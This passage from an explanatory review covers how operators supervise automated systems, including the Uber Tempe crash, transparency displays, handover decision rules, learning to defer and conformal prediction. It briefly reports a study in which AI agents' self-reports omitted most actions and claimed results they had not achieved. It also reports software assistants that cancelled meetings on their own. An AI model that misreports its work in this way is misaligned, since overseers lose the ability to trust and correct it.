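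Uber could have discovered the problem from its cabin video. Over about ten months, its managers had used the video to identify 18 operators who broke the phone policy, but they seldom checked it unless someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video.

The system also depended on the operator more than necessary. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path with its braking switched on, and the car avoided her in 17 of them.

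When Uber resumed testing that December, it brought back the second person, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the weaknesses. The camera would probably have detected someone watching television, but it would not detect someone who faces the road while thinking about something else, because it records only where the driver looks.

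### Showing what the machine is doing

A camera can make people look, but the display must also show them useful information. Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* lists what an operator needs to know about an automated partner, including its goals, assigned tasks, plans, current status, ability to carry out those tasks and next actions. Designers call providing this information transparency. For the river drone, a display might show that the goal is to search the east bank, that the drone has slowed because of mist, and that it will turn back in three minutes.

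Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 controlled experiments in 2024 and found a general trend towards better awareness and performance when operators had extra information about the system. Workload did not rise when people were supervising a machine or responding to its proposals, though results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the extra information into the main display. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites their review in its work on interfaces for driving systems that fail silently, leaving the driver to notice the failure without a warning.

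*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships and the people who supervise them from shore, concludes that transparency does not always lead people to trust a machine the right amount. Trust also depends on how reliable and predictable the system is, how well it supports the task, and what operators' training has led them to expect.

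In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers judged software agents that direct aircraft. A display marked the aircraft that an agent had treated as relevant, and the controllers compared these with the instructions it issued. They often decided that the agent had picked the wrong aircraft or made a poor plan, and they adjusted their trust accordingly. They found one agent, Hawk, easier to interpret than another, Falcon, so the same kind of display may not suit every agent design.

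Unlike many operators, the controllers already knew which aircraft mattered, so they could check the explanation against their own judgement.

### When explanations mislead

The team behind the rescue drones tested explanations on people who had to judge unclear video quickly (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021, *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*). They first showed recorded missions to 26 students taking a course on drone software. When several things happened at once, 83 percent of the students could not understand or verify everything. The researchers then simplified the display so that it gave a full explanation, with video frames as evidence, only when the software's confidence was low. Otherwise, a short label beside the drone named the event and the response, such as mist and flying lower.

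They tested the new display on 78 people recruited online, who each watched one of five missions, and on seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. Each video lasted about 90 seconds and stopped for questions, as in SAGAT. In three missions, two drones reported events at the same time, and in two of those missions, one drone was wrong. The researchers compared those two. With short labels, 64 percent of the online participants understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48 percent with detailed explanations.

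This gap of 16 percentage points is suggestive at best, because the 78 participants were spread over five videos, so it represents only a few people, and different people watched different missions. The participants' comments do support the finding. The most common complaint was that everything happened too fast, and one of the experienced participants had time to read the details for only one drone.

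In another mission, the software mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. The software was confident, so the display gave only the short label, without the video frames as evidence. Even so, five of the seven experienced participants accepted that a person was there, although they could check the drone's live video on the screen. The online participants answered 23 percent of the questions about this mission correctly, compared with 62.5 percent for a mission in which the software was right. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to believe the machine, but their experiment cannot quite establish this because it included no mission without an explanation for comparison.

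Workload in this study depended more on how many events people had to check than on how much detail they got about each. When two drones reported events and one was wrong, median workload on a scale from 0 to 100 was 86 with short labels and 84.5 with detailed explanations. In missions with a single event, it was 66 with short labels and 72.5 with detailed explanations. People coped with the extra event by checking less. When one drone reported an event, more than 80 percent looked at the video or wanted to. When two did and one was wrong, only about 20 percent looked at both videos.

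### Using touch and space

Much of the difficulty comes from reading several things at once, so designers have tried sending some of the information through other senses. Wang and colleagues gave 18 people a vest with 40 small vibrating motors and had them monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds, a sound signalled danger and up to three other vehicles closed in. Motors on the back of the vest indicated the direction of each threat, so participants felt even a car approaching from ahead on their backs and had to work out its direction from where the vest vibrated. In the drone scenes, a vibration on the chest or abdomen also indicated whether the threat was above or below. Participants used the screens alone, the vest alone and both together.

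| Average rating | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

The vest raised people's ratings of their own awareness without significantly increasing their workload, although with 18 people a modest increase could have gone undetected. Monitoring the drone was harder than monitoring the car. Threats to the drone could come from 14 positions at three heights, and threats to the car from eight positions around it.

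The awareness scores come from SART, which lowers the score when participants rate a task as more demanding. With screens only, the score was 5.3 points lower for the drone than for the car. Based on the average ratings, the drone's higher demand lowered the score by 5.6 points and poorer understanding lowered it by another 2.1, while the extra attention that participants reported giving raised it by 2.4. Most of the apparent loss of awareness therefore reflects participants' reports that the task was harder.

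The same caution applies to the surprising result that people rated their awareness higher with the screens off and only the vest on. They may have known more about the threats, or they may have had less to deal with. A better argument for the vest is that ratings of understanding, considered separately, were significantly higher with the vest and screens together than with the screens alone. Participants also said aloud how many threats there were and where, but the analysis rests on their ratings, not on the accuracy of these answers. Because a sound announced each danger after ten seconds, the experiment tested how well people locate a threat they know about, not whether the vest would alert someone who had been watching an uneventful screen for an hour.

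Xu and colleagues' FleetScape headset is meant to reduce the effort of combining separate maps, camera views and status lists. It shows each drone's position in a miniature three-dimensional city on a virtual table. In an early version, selecting a drone made the view turn, zoom in and follow it automatically. Pilots said this made them lose track of the wider mission, so the final version zooms more gently. When a pilot takes manual control, a yellow marker appears on that drone in both the miniature city and the flat map, which should make mode confusion less likely.

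Six experienced pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. Their awareness of the drones' state, measured by questions asked while the simulation was frozen, averaged 0.86 out of 1 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Their workload rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then 6.3 on a ten-point scale. Every pilot used the same miniature-city display, so the results don't show whether it was better than an ordinary screen.

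As the fleet grew from 5 to 15 drones, the pilots became better at naming the buildings where drones were working (their score rose from 0.65 to 0.80) but worse at saying how many buildings had finished surfaces (0.85 to 0.58). An average of the two scores would have hidden most of this change. Naming the active buildings may get easier with a larger fleet, because "all of them" is often a good guess with 15 drones and five buildings. But a display full of moving drones may also help people see where work is happening without helping them understand how much is finished.

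### Keeping the operator active

If passive watching weakens an operator's understanding, giving the operator real work should preserve it. The experiment in which software returned an engine-monitoring task for ten minutes suggests that it does. The effect, however, depends on which part of the work the operator keeps.

Kaber and Endsley had 30 students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, under ten divisions of labour between student and computer. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation cut out three times, leaving the student to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times to ask SAGAT questions. While the automation worked, students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They cleared fewer when they worked out the strategy together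 with the computer, perhaps because considering its suggestions was extra work.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber's fuller account of a 30-person experiment of this kind, reports that people recovered more slowly from automation failures when they had not been physically carrying out the task. Awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer selected the option, which does not fit well with the advice from Onnasch's team to keep the operator choosing. Clearing boxes is a simple game, and a student who no longer has to choose between them may be free to watch the whole screen, while a grid operator who stops choosing power stations may have no such reason to keep studying the grid.

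Both results suggest that an "approve" button is a weak way to keep an operator involved, because the operator can press it without working anything out. It would be better to ask the river drone's operator to choose the next stretch of bank to search, which requires knowing where the drone has already searched and how much battery it has left.

### Summaries at the moment of handover

Staying active will not keep an operator informed about everything, so a machine that hands over a decision can also give a short account of what has happened. The pilots who struggled to work together again after one had been asleep had no set procedure for such a briefing. The river drone might report that it has tried twice to pass under a bridge, lost its position signal both times, and must turn back within three minutes.

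Software can now write these accounts in fluent prose, but they can omit or misstate what the system did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared software agents' reports on their own work with records of what they had done. The reports mentioned about 9 percent of the agents' actions, and a reader could reconstruct about 20 percent. The reports concentrated on outcomes. Most of the unsupported claims that the researchers examined by hand described results for which the agent had not taken the necessary action.

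These agents worked on computers, so the percentages may not carry over to a drone or a ship. But a summary that leaves out the steps would be especially unhelpful in a handover, because the operator needs to know what the machine has already tried. An operator who read "Path under the bridge blocked" would look for an obstacle when the problem was the position signal. It would be safer to draw the facts directly from the drone's log and include the time of each attempt and a link to the video.

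### Does situation awareness explain anything?

It is circular to say that the operator in the Tempe crash failed to brake because she had lost situation awareness, and then to cite her failure to brake as proof that she had lost it. The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that researchers could easily use the term this way, and others have since criticised accident reports that treat "loss of situation awareness" as a cause.

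Endsley replies that situation awareness is a state of knowledge that researchers can measure separately from the outcome. A freeze question produces a score before anyone knows how the trial will end. In the 1995 navigation experiment, awareness scores were related to how quickly people decided after the failure. The nuclear crews' awareness scores rose with automation while their handling of the failure stayed the same, which could not happen if situation awareness were a purely circular label.

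This answers the objection for experiments, but it also makes situation awareness a less powerful concept than its popularity suggests. A meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that the link between awareness and performance was modest on average and varied widely. The objection also still applies to accidents, because nobody could pause events to question the operator. The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash holds up because it relies on video of the operator's eyes, streaming records and tablet logs, and it would lose little without the concept of situation awareness.

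Another group of critics, including Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon, accept the term but disagree with Endsley about where awareness is found. They think it belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, and that no single member needs the complete picture as long as information reaches whoever needs it. The Tempe crash fits this description fairly well. The car had been tracking something in the road for more than five seconds without warning the operator in time to act. The cabin camera had recorded her looking down while the car was on the same street earlier that evening, but no supervisor was watching.

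Endsley objects that a sensor or display can hold information but is not aware of anything. Somebody has to understand the information, and each member of a team needs whatever awareness their own job requires, with some overlap where the jobs meet. Nguyen and colleagues describe critics who think this overlap is not enough to support teamwork. For example, two people can share a wrong belief, and a team that knows what each member has seen is better able to spot the error.

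The two sides disagree more about terminology than about design, but they also recommend different tests. Freeze questions put to one operator will not reveal that someone else did not pass on a warning. Jamie Gorman and colleagues therefore proposed watching how a whole team responds to an unexpected event. A drone service could try this by cutting the video from one aircraft during an exercise and recording who notices, whom they tell, and whether the message reaches the person who can bring the aircraft home.

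## Deciding when to hand over a decision

An operator who understands the situation can help only if the machine hands over the right decision in time. Suppose the river drone is carrying a float and spots what looks like a person in the water. It can drop the float without consulting the operator, or pass the decision to the operator and circle until the operator answers. Its software needs a rule for choosing between these options, and each of the obvious rules fails in some situations.

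### Four simple triggers

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reviews four triggers that earlier systems used. The simplest hands over a decision whenever the machine's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This ignores whether the answer would change what the machine does. For example, a drone that can't tell a log from a barrel will fly past either one. The operator also may not know any better than the machine. If mist hides the river from the camera, an operator watching the video can't see it either.

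If a system hands over a decision whenever the possible harm passes a threshold, a person gets the most dangerous decisions, but some of these are also the most urgent. In Tempe, Uber's car delayed hard braking for a second just before the impact, partly to let the operator step in.

Lack of capability seems a safer trigger, because handing over a decision the machine can't make risks little, but capability is usually a matter of degree. The drone's software may recognise swimmers well at noon and badly at dusk. The trigger also doesn't specify what the machine should do if no operator responds.

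Under the last trigger, the machine hands over a decision if doing so has the higher expected utility, which is the value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The calculation includes both uncertainty and harm, so it covers much of what the other triggers are meant to capture. Eric Horvitz used this rule in LookOut, a calendar program that chose between acting, asking the user and staying out of the way. Scerri and colleagues point out that LookOut made no allowance for a user who answered late or not at all. That omission is much more serious for a drone circling over a swimmer than for a program whose user is sitting at the screen.

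### Weighing a mistake against a delay

A usable rule can start from expected utility and add the cost of waiting. Let *p* be the probability that the machine decides wrongly, *q* the probability that the operator does, and *C* the cost of a wrong decision. If the machine acts alone, its mistakes cost *pC* on average. If it hands the decision over, the operator's mistakes cost *qC*, the interruption costs a fixed amount *c*, and each of the *t* seconds spent waiting costs *w*. Handing over is worthwhile when

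(*p* − *q*)*C* > *c* + *wt*

The left side is the saving from fewer mistakes, and the right side is the price of getting it.

Suppose the drone is wrong 5 percent of the time and the operator 2 percent. Count a wrong decision as 1,000 units of harm, an interruption as 5 and each second of waiting as 1. The operator's lower error rate reduces expected harm by 30 units, so the drone should hand over the decision if the expected wait is under 25 seconds. If the operator is wrong 4 percent of the time, the reduction falls to 10 units and the break-even wait to 5 seconds. If the operator is wrong 5 percent of the time, the drone should never hand over the decision, even if the operator would answer instantly. The drone's uncertainty is the same in all three cases, so a trigger based on uncertainty alone would treat them the same way.

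An operator's error rate also changes during a shift. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (Firouznia, Peng and Hui, 2018) splits jobs between automation and a supervisor using a model in which people decide best under moderate stress. That work is theoretical, but *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from about 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning.

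A single value of *C* also counts every kind of mistake the same. Suppose a wasted float is a loss of 100 units and a missed swimmer a loss of 10,000. A drone that wastes a float in 5 percent of cases loses 5 units per decision on average, while an operator who misses a swimmer in 1 percent of cases loses 100, despite making fewer mistakes. The designer then has to estimate the probability and loss separately for each kind of mistake.

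### Asking, waiting and taking the decision back

The inequality requires a known wait, but the operator's reply time is unknown until the reply arrives. Suppose reply times follow an exponential distribution with an average of ten seconds, so the chance of a reply in the next second is the same however long the drone has already waited. Suppose also that a rescue boat will enter the drop area after ten seconds, so any later decision carries an extra penalty of 200 units.

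With the average wait of ten seconds, the original inequality favours asking, since 30 is more than 15. But about 37 percent of replies take longer than ten seconds. Using the 2 percent error rate for the operator, the average costs are:

| Strategy | Interruption | Waiting | Mistakes | Lateness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 5 | 10 | 20 | 74 | 109 |
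| Ask, then act alone after 10 seconds | 5 | 6 | 31 | 0 | 42 |

Asking without a time limit is the worst choice, although asking with a limit is the best.

Scerri and colleagues call a planned sequence of this kind a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A means that the autonomous system (A) gives a human (H) five minutes to respond and then acts alone. Their formal problem has six parts: the machine, the team's joint activity, the machine's role in it, the constraints that tie this role to the work of others, the decision, and everyone who could make it. In the drone example, the joint activity is the rescue, the drone's role is to deliver the float, and one constraint is that the float must fall before the boat arrives. Either the operator or the drone can make the decision.

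The machine has two types of action. It can transfer the decision to someone, including back to itself, or it can change the constraints to buy time, which they write as D. The drone might ask the boat crew to hold back, for instance. The problem is to find the sequence with the highest expected utility for the whole team. For asking an operator and taking the decision back at time *T*, that utility is

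EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*)[*Q*ₒ(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*)[*Q*ₘ(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, *S*(*T*) is the probability that none has come by *T*, *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₘ are the expected quality of the operator's and the machine's decisions, and *W* is the accumulated cost of delay. The integral covers replies that arrive by *T*, and the last term covers the case where none does. In the drone example, *Q*ₒ is −20 and *Q*ₘ is −50, and the formula gives about −37. Subtracting 5 units for the interruption, which the general formula leaves out, gives about −42, which the table shows as a total of 42.

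The formula also shows when the machine should take a decision back. Scerri and colleagues prove that it should do so if, at some point, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the operator's decision over its own. Without the boat, the operator's advantage is 30 units and the loss from further waiting averages only 10, so the drone should wait indefinitely, losing 35 units in total. The boat adds 200 units to the loss from waiting past ten seconds, so the drone should act just before then.

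The advice to wait indefinitely depends on a reply staying equally likely after a long silence. But an operator who has not answered after a minute has probably left the desk or lost the connection, so a designer should let the estimated chance of a reply fall as the silence lengthens.

Giving the operator more time can be worthwhile even if the delay causes some loss. Suppose the drone can hold the boat back for another ten seconds at a loss of 5 units, and does so only if the operator has not answered by the original deadline. Its average loss then falls from about 42 units to just under 40. The delay would stop being worthwhile if it caused a loss of about 13 units. Scerri and colleagues found that such delays are most valuable when the chance of a reply is moderate. The extra time makes little difference if the operator nearly always answers promptly or rarely answers at all.

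No single strategy is best in every situation. When Scerri and colleagues generated random sets of decision makers, reply times and penalties, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70 percent of cases. It was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable person and leave it there if the penalty for waiting grew slowly. When the penalty grew quickly, the system usually did best to ask briefly and then act.

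### One-shot transfers in an office

The team developed this approach after simpler rules had failed in their own workplace, the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California. In a system called Electric Elves, each researcher had a software assistant named Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user to give talks. An early version learned from users' past choices when to act on its own and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, even when colleagues were already waiting in the meeting room.

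The designers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday acted alone. One Friday assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. Friday also cancelled a meeting with the division director after generalising too far from its training examples, and postponed another meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The time limit ended the waiting but forced Friday to make decisions it was poorly equipped to make. According to the team's model, this strategy, H(5)A, works well when the assistant decides about as well as its user, and very badly when the user's decisions are ten times better.

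They replaced the fixed rule with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome, and the rewards and penalties. An algorithm uses the model to find the best action in every state, accounting for later consequences. Friday's states included who had control, whether anyone had replied, how close the meeting was and where the user was. Location mattered because users took about five minutes to answer at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device. The resulting policy might ask the user, wait, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user was still out of the department.

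The calculated utilities show why no single rule could suit every meeting. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone scored 14.8, waiting indefinitely −277, and asking before acting 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking before acting scored 14.6, the same as acting alone.

Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings without repeating the earlier disasters. This is encouraging, but there was no controlled comparison, and the team noted that the subjectivity of users' feedback made it hard to tell whether the decisions were optimal. It is also unusually easy to delay a decision in an office, whereas a car can slow down but cannot put off a junction by 15 minutes.

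Counterintuitively, Friday was least autonomous when the penalty for rescheduling a meeting was moderate. The researchers raised this penalty in the model, recalculated the policy each time, and counted the states in which Friday would ask its user. The count rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, mistakes did little harm and Friday could decide alone, and when it was very high, Friday could confidently leave the meeting where it was. Raising the penalty for colleagues' waiting time produced a similar peak, but in that case the count fell because Friday could no longer risk a slow reply.

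These counts cover some 2,800 possible states, not observed requests, but they are a reason not to assume that higher stakes always call for more questions. The policy also assumed that users always answered correctly (*q* = 0 in the notation above), which makes asking look better than it is. And Friday considered each decision separately, although a person who is handed many decisions is less likely to answer any one of them promptly. This is a serious problem when one operator supervises a fleet.

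Users could override the calculation with fixed constraints. Some forbade their Fridays from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required the program to request their input in particular situations. The same mechanism would suit a drone service that must never drop a float near a boat without approval, regardless of the calculation's result.

Scerri and colleagues also applied the model to an earlier experiment in which Michael Goodrich and others measured how the performance of robot teams fell when the operator neglected them. Robots with more autonomy tolerated neglect better. The model reproduced the general shape of the results, but it had not been fitted closely enough to predict the actual scores.

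*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) recommends transfer-of-control strategies as a basis for deciding when AI agents should act, ask, wait or return control.

### Learning who is more likely to be right

All these calculations need values for *p* and *q*, and both vary from case to case. An operator may be better than the software at recognising a swimmer in glare but worse at spotting one in a thermal image. *Learning to defer* is a way of estimating such differences from past cases. The software learns when to leave the answer to an expert while it learns its own task.

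As Mou and colleagues explain, the best rule for minimising errors is to defer a case *x* when

P(expert correct | *x*) ≥ P(software's best answer correct | *x*)

In one common method, the software has an extra output for "defer" alongside its possible answers. Training strengthens the right answer in every case, and also strengthens "defer" in cases the expert got right. For a new case, the software picks the strongest output. In 1957, C. K. Chow studied programs that could reject unclear cases. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues took account of the expert's strengths and biases, and in 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag supplied a training objective that leads to the rule above.

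The rule is the handover inequality with the terms for interruption and waiting set to zero. It compares how likely the system and the operator are to be right, but doesn't consider whether a small advantage justifies an interruption or a ten-second delay. Even with a good estimate of who is right, a drone would still need a calculation like the one above.

Mou and colleagues address another weakness, the assumption that the expert's skill stays the same. Their software adjusts how often it defers based on the expert's recent record and patterns of fatigue seen in training. They tested it on sequences of 50 images, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people labelling pictures. For the simulated expert whose accuracy dropped sharply after the thirtieth image, the software and expert together were 93.7 percent accurate, compared with 90.4 percent under ordinary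 learning to defer. The gains for the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. When the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, they found similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from learning the typical pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, although feedback mattered more when the expert deviated from the pattern. The method also helped in a separate test on chest X-rays, but the researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue in that test to make the methods easier to tell apart.

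A system of this kind can also keep bypassing an expert who has recovered from fatigue, because it gets data on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. They also warn that taking cases away from an apparently weak expert reduces oversight if the software is making the mistakes.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies conditions closer to those of an operations room. The experts it models can become less accurate or unavailable, and in its main experiments the penalty for consulting an expert is a tenth of the penalty for an error. The software keeps learning while it works, but it needs many decisions with known outcomes. A drone service that drops three floats a year will not collect enough data to estimate how well its operators make that choice.

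Robots have begun to learn more directly whether asking for help is useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot explores while a remote operator can guide it with waypoints, positions for it to move to. The robot repeatedly chooses between continuing alone and requesting help, based on its own state, its surroundings and the results of earlier requests. The paper models this choice as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the robot cannot directly observe parts of the state, including the operator's expertise and whether help is likely to improve progress. The robot therefore has reason to stop asking for help that makes no difference.

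### Robots that ask when several answers remain

Another method, *conformal prediction*, turns a program's unreliable confidence scores into a short list of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 85 percent of the time. A robot can act if the list contains one action and ask for help if it contains several. A 2023 system called KnowNo introduced this method to robots that used a language model to plan their actions (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).

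The designer sets the threshold using calibration cases with known answers. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the program assigned to the right answer. With 80 cases and an 85 percent target, the threshold is the 69th-lowest score, because 81 × 0.85, rounded up, is 69. If that score is 0.7, the robot lists every option with a probability of at least 0.3. A robot that rates the left bin at 0.55 and the right bin at 0.40 would list both, so it asks the operator.

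KnowNo assumed that the robot could carry out whatever plan it chose. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot arm generates ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. One AI model describes the outcomes in words, and another compares them with the instruction to narrow the options, which also include "none of the above". If a single movement remains, the arm carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks which result the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and correct its movement, and later learns from the correction.

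Asking which result the person wants is a query, and asking someone to take the controls is a handover.

The researchers compared their method with two other ways of triggering human corrections. In one, a person watched and stepped in at will. In the other, the robot requested help whenever several versions of its control software disagreed. The table gives the share of steps in each attempt in which a human intervened.

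| Method | Moving a cup | Inserting a block | Simulated nut on a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| Person steps in at will | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Robot asks when its software disagrees | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Counting each question as a single step favours a method that asks questions. But the count leaves out the effort of watching the arm continuously, which only the person stepping in at will had to do. Disagreement between versions of the software led to more interventions in every task, probably because a robot can grasp a cup in several equally good ways.

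Asking also helped the robot complete its tasks when instructions were ambiguous, raising its success rate by 15 percentage points over a version that relied on its own confidence estimates. That difference is about three of 20 trials, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

A robot could reach the target by asking about everything, so reaching it proves little by itself. When the researchers had the AI model reason step by step before estimating its confidence, the robot asked for clarification in nearly 100 percent of cases in some tests. They got shorter lists by having the model first consider what the person might have meant. For example, when told to use the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", the model had to allow for a left-handed user even if all ten movements went to the right.

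Conformal prediction also leaves out most of the handover inequality. The designer chooses an error rate, but the method does not account for the harm of a mistake, the drawbacks of waiting or the chance that the operator answers wrongly, so someone still has to decide that 85 percent is enough for a cup but not for a float.

### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

The 85 percent is an average over all cases. If a tenth of the drone's flights are in mist, its list could include the right answer 93 percent of the time in clear weather and 13 percent in mist, and still average 85 percent.

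The average holds only if calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their probabilities. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) describes this condition as hard to verify and often violated in practice. Yuan and colleagues drew their test cases from the same distribution as their calibration cases, so their results do not show how the robot would behave in an unfamiliar kitchen.

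*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds how much a shift in conditions can weaken the guarantee. For a large calibration set, a shift of size *d* can raise the permitted error rate by up to 2*d* − *d*², where *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. A shift of 0.1 could thus reduce an 85 percent guarantee to 66 percent. The actual loss may be smaller, and some changes do no harm. For instance, starting a robot farther from obstacles need not change the distribution of its errors.

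This failure can be severe. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict the risk of chronic kidney disease. On patients from a different dataset, the models' lists of possible answers contained the right one only 22 to 25 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent. Some models still gave a single answer for almost every patient, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. A robot that doesn't ask for help when its list has only one item would have acted alone nearly every time.

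The handover inequality fails in the same way when the drone underestimates its own error rate. If mist raises that rate to 5 percent but the software still reports 1 percent, the drone compares 1 percent with the operator's 2 percent and never asks for help, even if a reply would take five seconds and bring a net benefit of 20 units. The rescue drone that followed an object after misclassifying it as a person with high confidence would not have asked for help either.

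*Recalibration* is the simplest remedy. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that even a change in how common each type of case was could break the guarantee, and recommended collecting new calibration cases for each new setting. This is practical for a drone moving from one river to another if someone labels enough images first, but it does not help when the drone first meets unexpected fog.

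Other methods try to correct for the change without labelled examples. The method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recovered some of the lost coverage on standard image collections, but it made the lists longer. With longer lists, a robot that asks whenever its list holds more than one option asks more questions and takes up more of the operator's attention.

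Researchers are also trying to improve the confidence estimates themselves. *SAFECAST* (2026) tested a failure detector for robots whose software turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. Training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered scenes made it more robust to new conditions. *CalVLA* (2026) used the success or failure of past tasks to train a similar robot's confidence estimates. The robot became better at telling which attempts would fail, but it completed fewer tasks on average. The results did not settle whether the method beat a much simpler way of reading confidence from the software.

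A confidence score is still not safe as the only trigger. A design can add limits that do not depend on the score. For example, Gil and colleagues' car starts a handover when it is about to leave the conditions it can handle. A design can also occasionally send the operator a decision with a high confidence score. The operator's answers would help reveal a drop in accuracy that might be missed if the operator saw only low-confidence decisions.

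### Foreseeing a handover

If a machine asks for help early, some of the wait for a reply can pass before the delay does any harm. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a car should plan ahead while driving to find situations it could not handle alone. A planner would simulate the car's intended actions in a simplified model of the road, and a second program would use logical rules to judge how dangerous each predicted situation was. The planner would then look for a way to avoid the danger. If it found none, the car would warn the driver and explain why. The paper described the system and an experiment but reported no results.

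In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (2021), Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues tested takeover requests with 23 people who played a tablet game in a driving simulator until they had to take over. A beep always signaled the takeover 15 seconds before a construction zone. Sometimes they also heard a spoken warning 15 seconds before the beep, an explanation of the danger after the beep, or a warning and explanation together before it.

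Thirteen drivers ranked the early warning with an explanation first, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. The extra time seems to have mattered more than the explanation. Adding an explanation did not significantly change drivers' rankings of the early warning, and a beep followed by an explanation was not significantly better than the beep alone. One driver said the explanation after the beep was so distracting that they forgot to take over.

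Time pressure was the only workload or trust rating that differed significantly, averaging 6.6 on a 20-point scale with the beep alone and 2.5 with the simple early warning. The experiment was smaller than planned because the pandemic closed the university, and it focused on drivers' preferences rather than how well they drove after taking over. The researchers scripted the warnings, so the results support giving drivers more notice but do not show that a planner can provide it.

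Wiehr and colleagues estimate that thirty seconds of foresight covers roughly 300 to 800 metres at city speeds. A map or traffic service can show a construction zone that far ahead, but not that a nearby driver is about to run a red light. Cars could warn one another about a driver already behaving erratically, but only if enough of them shared what their sensors detected.

The drone example shows roughly how much it helps to predict a decision. Suppose the drone can predict the float decision 20 seconds before it has to make it. It asks the operator at once, keeps flying, and decides alone if no answer has come by then, so waiting adds no loss. The operator answers in time in 86 percent of cases, and the average loss falls from 42 units to 29. Each false prediction interrupts the operator needlessly, which adds a loss of 5 units. Asking early would therefore still reduce the total loss with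 two false predictions for every true one, but not with three. This assumes that the operator can judge the scene equally well 20 seconds early, when the swimmer may still be only a few pixels on the screen.

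## Alerts and questions while the machine keeps control

Two false warnings take only a few seconds of an operator's attention, but after fifty, the operator may ignore a real one. Designers are tempted to use alerts and questions freely because they leave the machine in control and so seem like the least demanding kind of help to request.

### Why most alerts about rare hazards are false

Alerting software usually turns noisy measurements into a score and alerts the operator when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but produces more false alerts. Only better measurements or better software can reduce both missed hazards and false alerts.

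The rarer the hazard, the larger the share of alerts that are false. Suppose a system checks once a minute for a hazard that is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. It detects 95 percent of hazards and gives a false alert in 2 percent of the checks without one. In 100,000 checks, the 100 with a hazard produce 95 correct alerts and the other 99,900 produce 1,998 false ones, so only about 1 alert in 22 is real. The operator gets nine or ten false alerts per eight-hour shift and a real one about every second shift.

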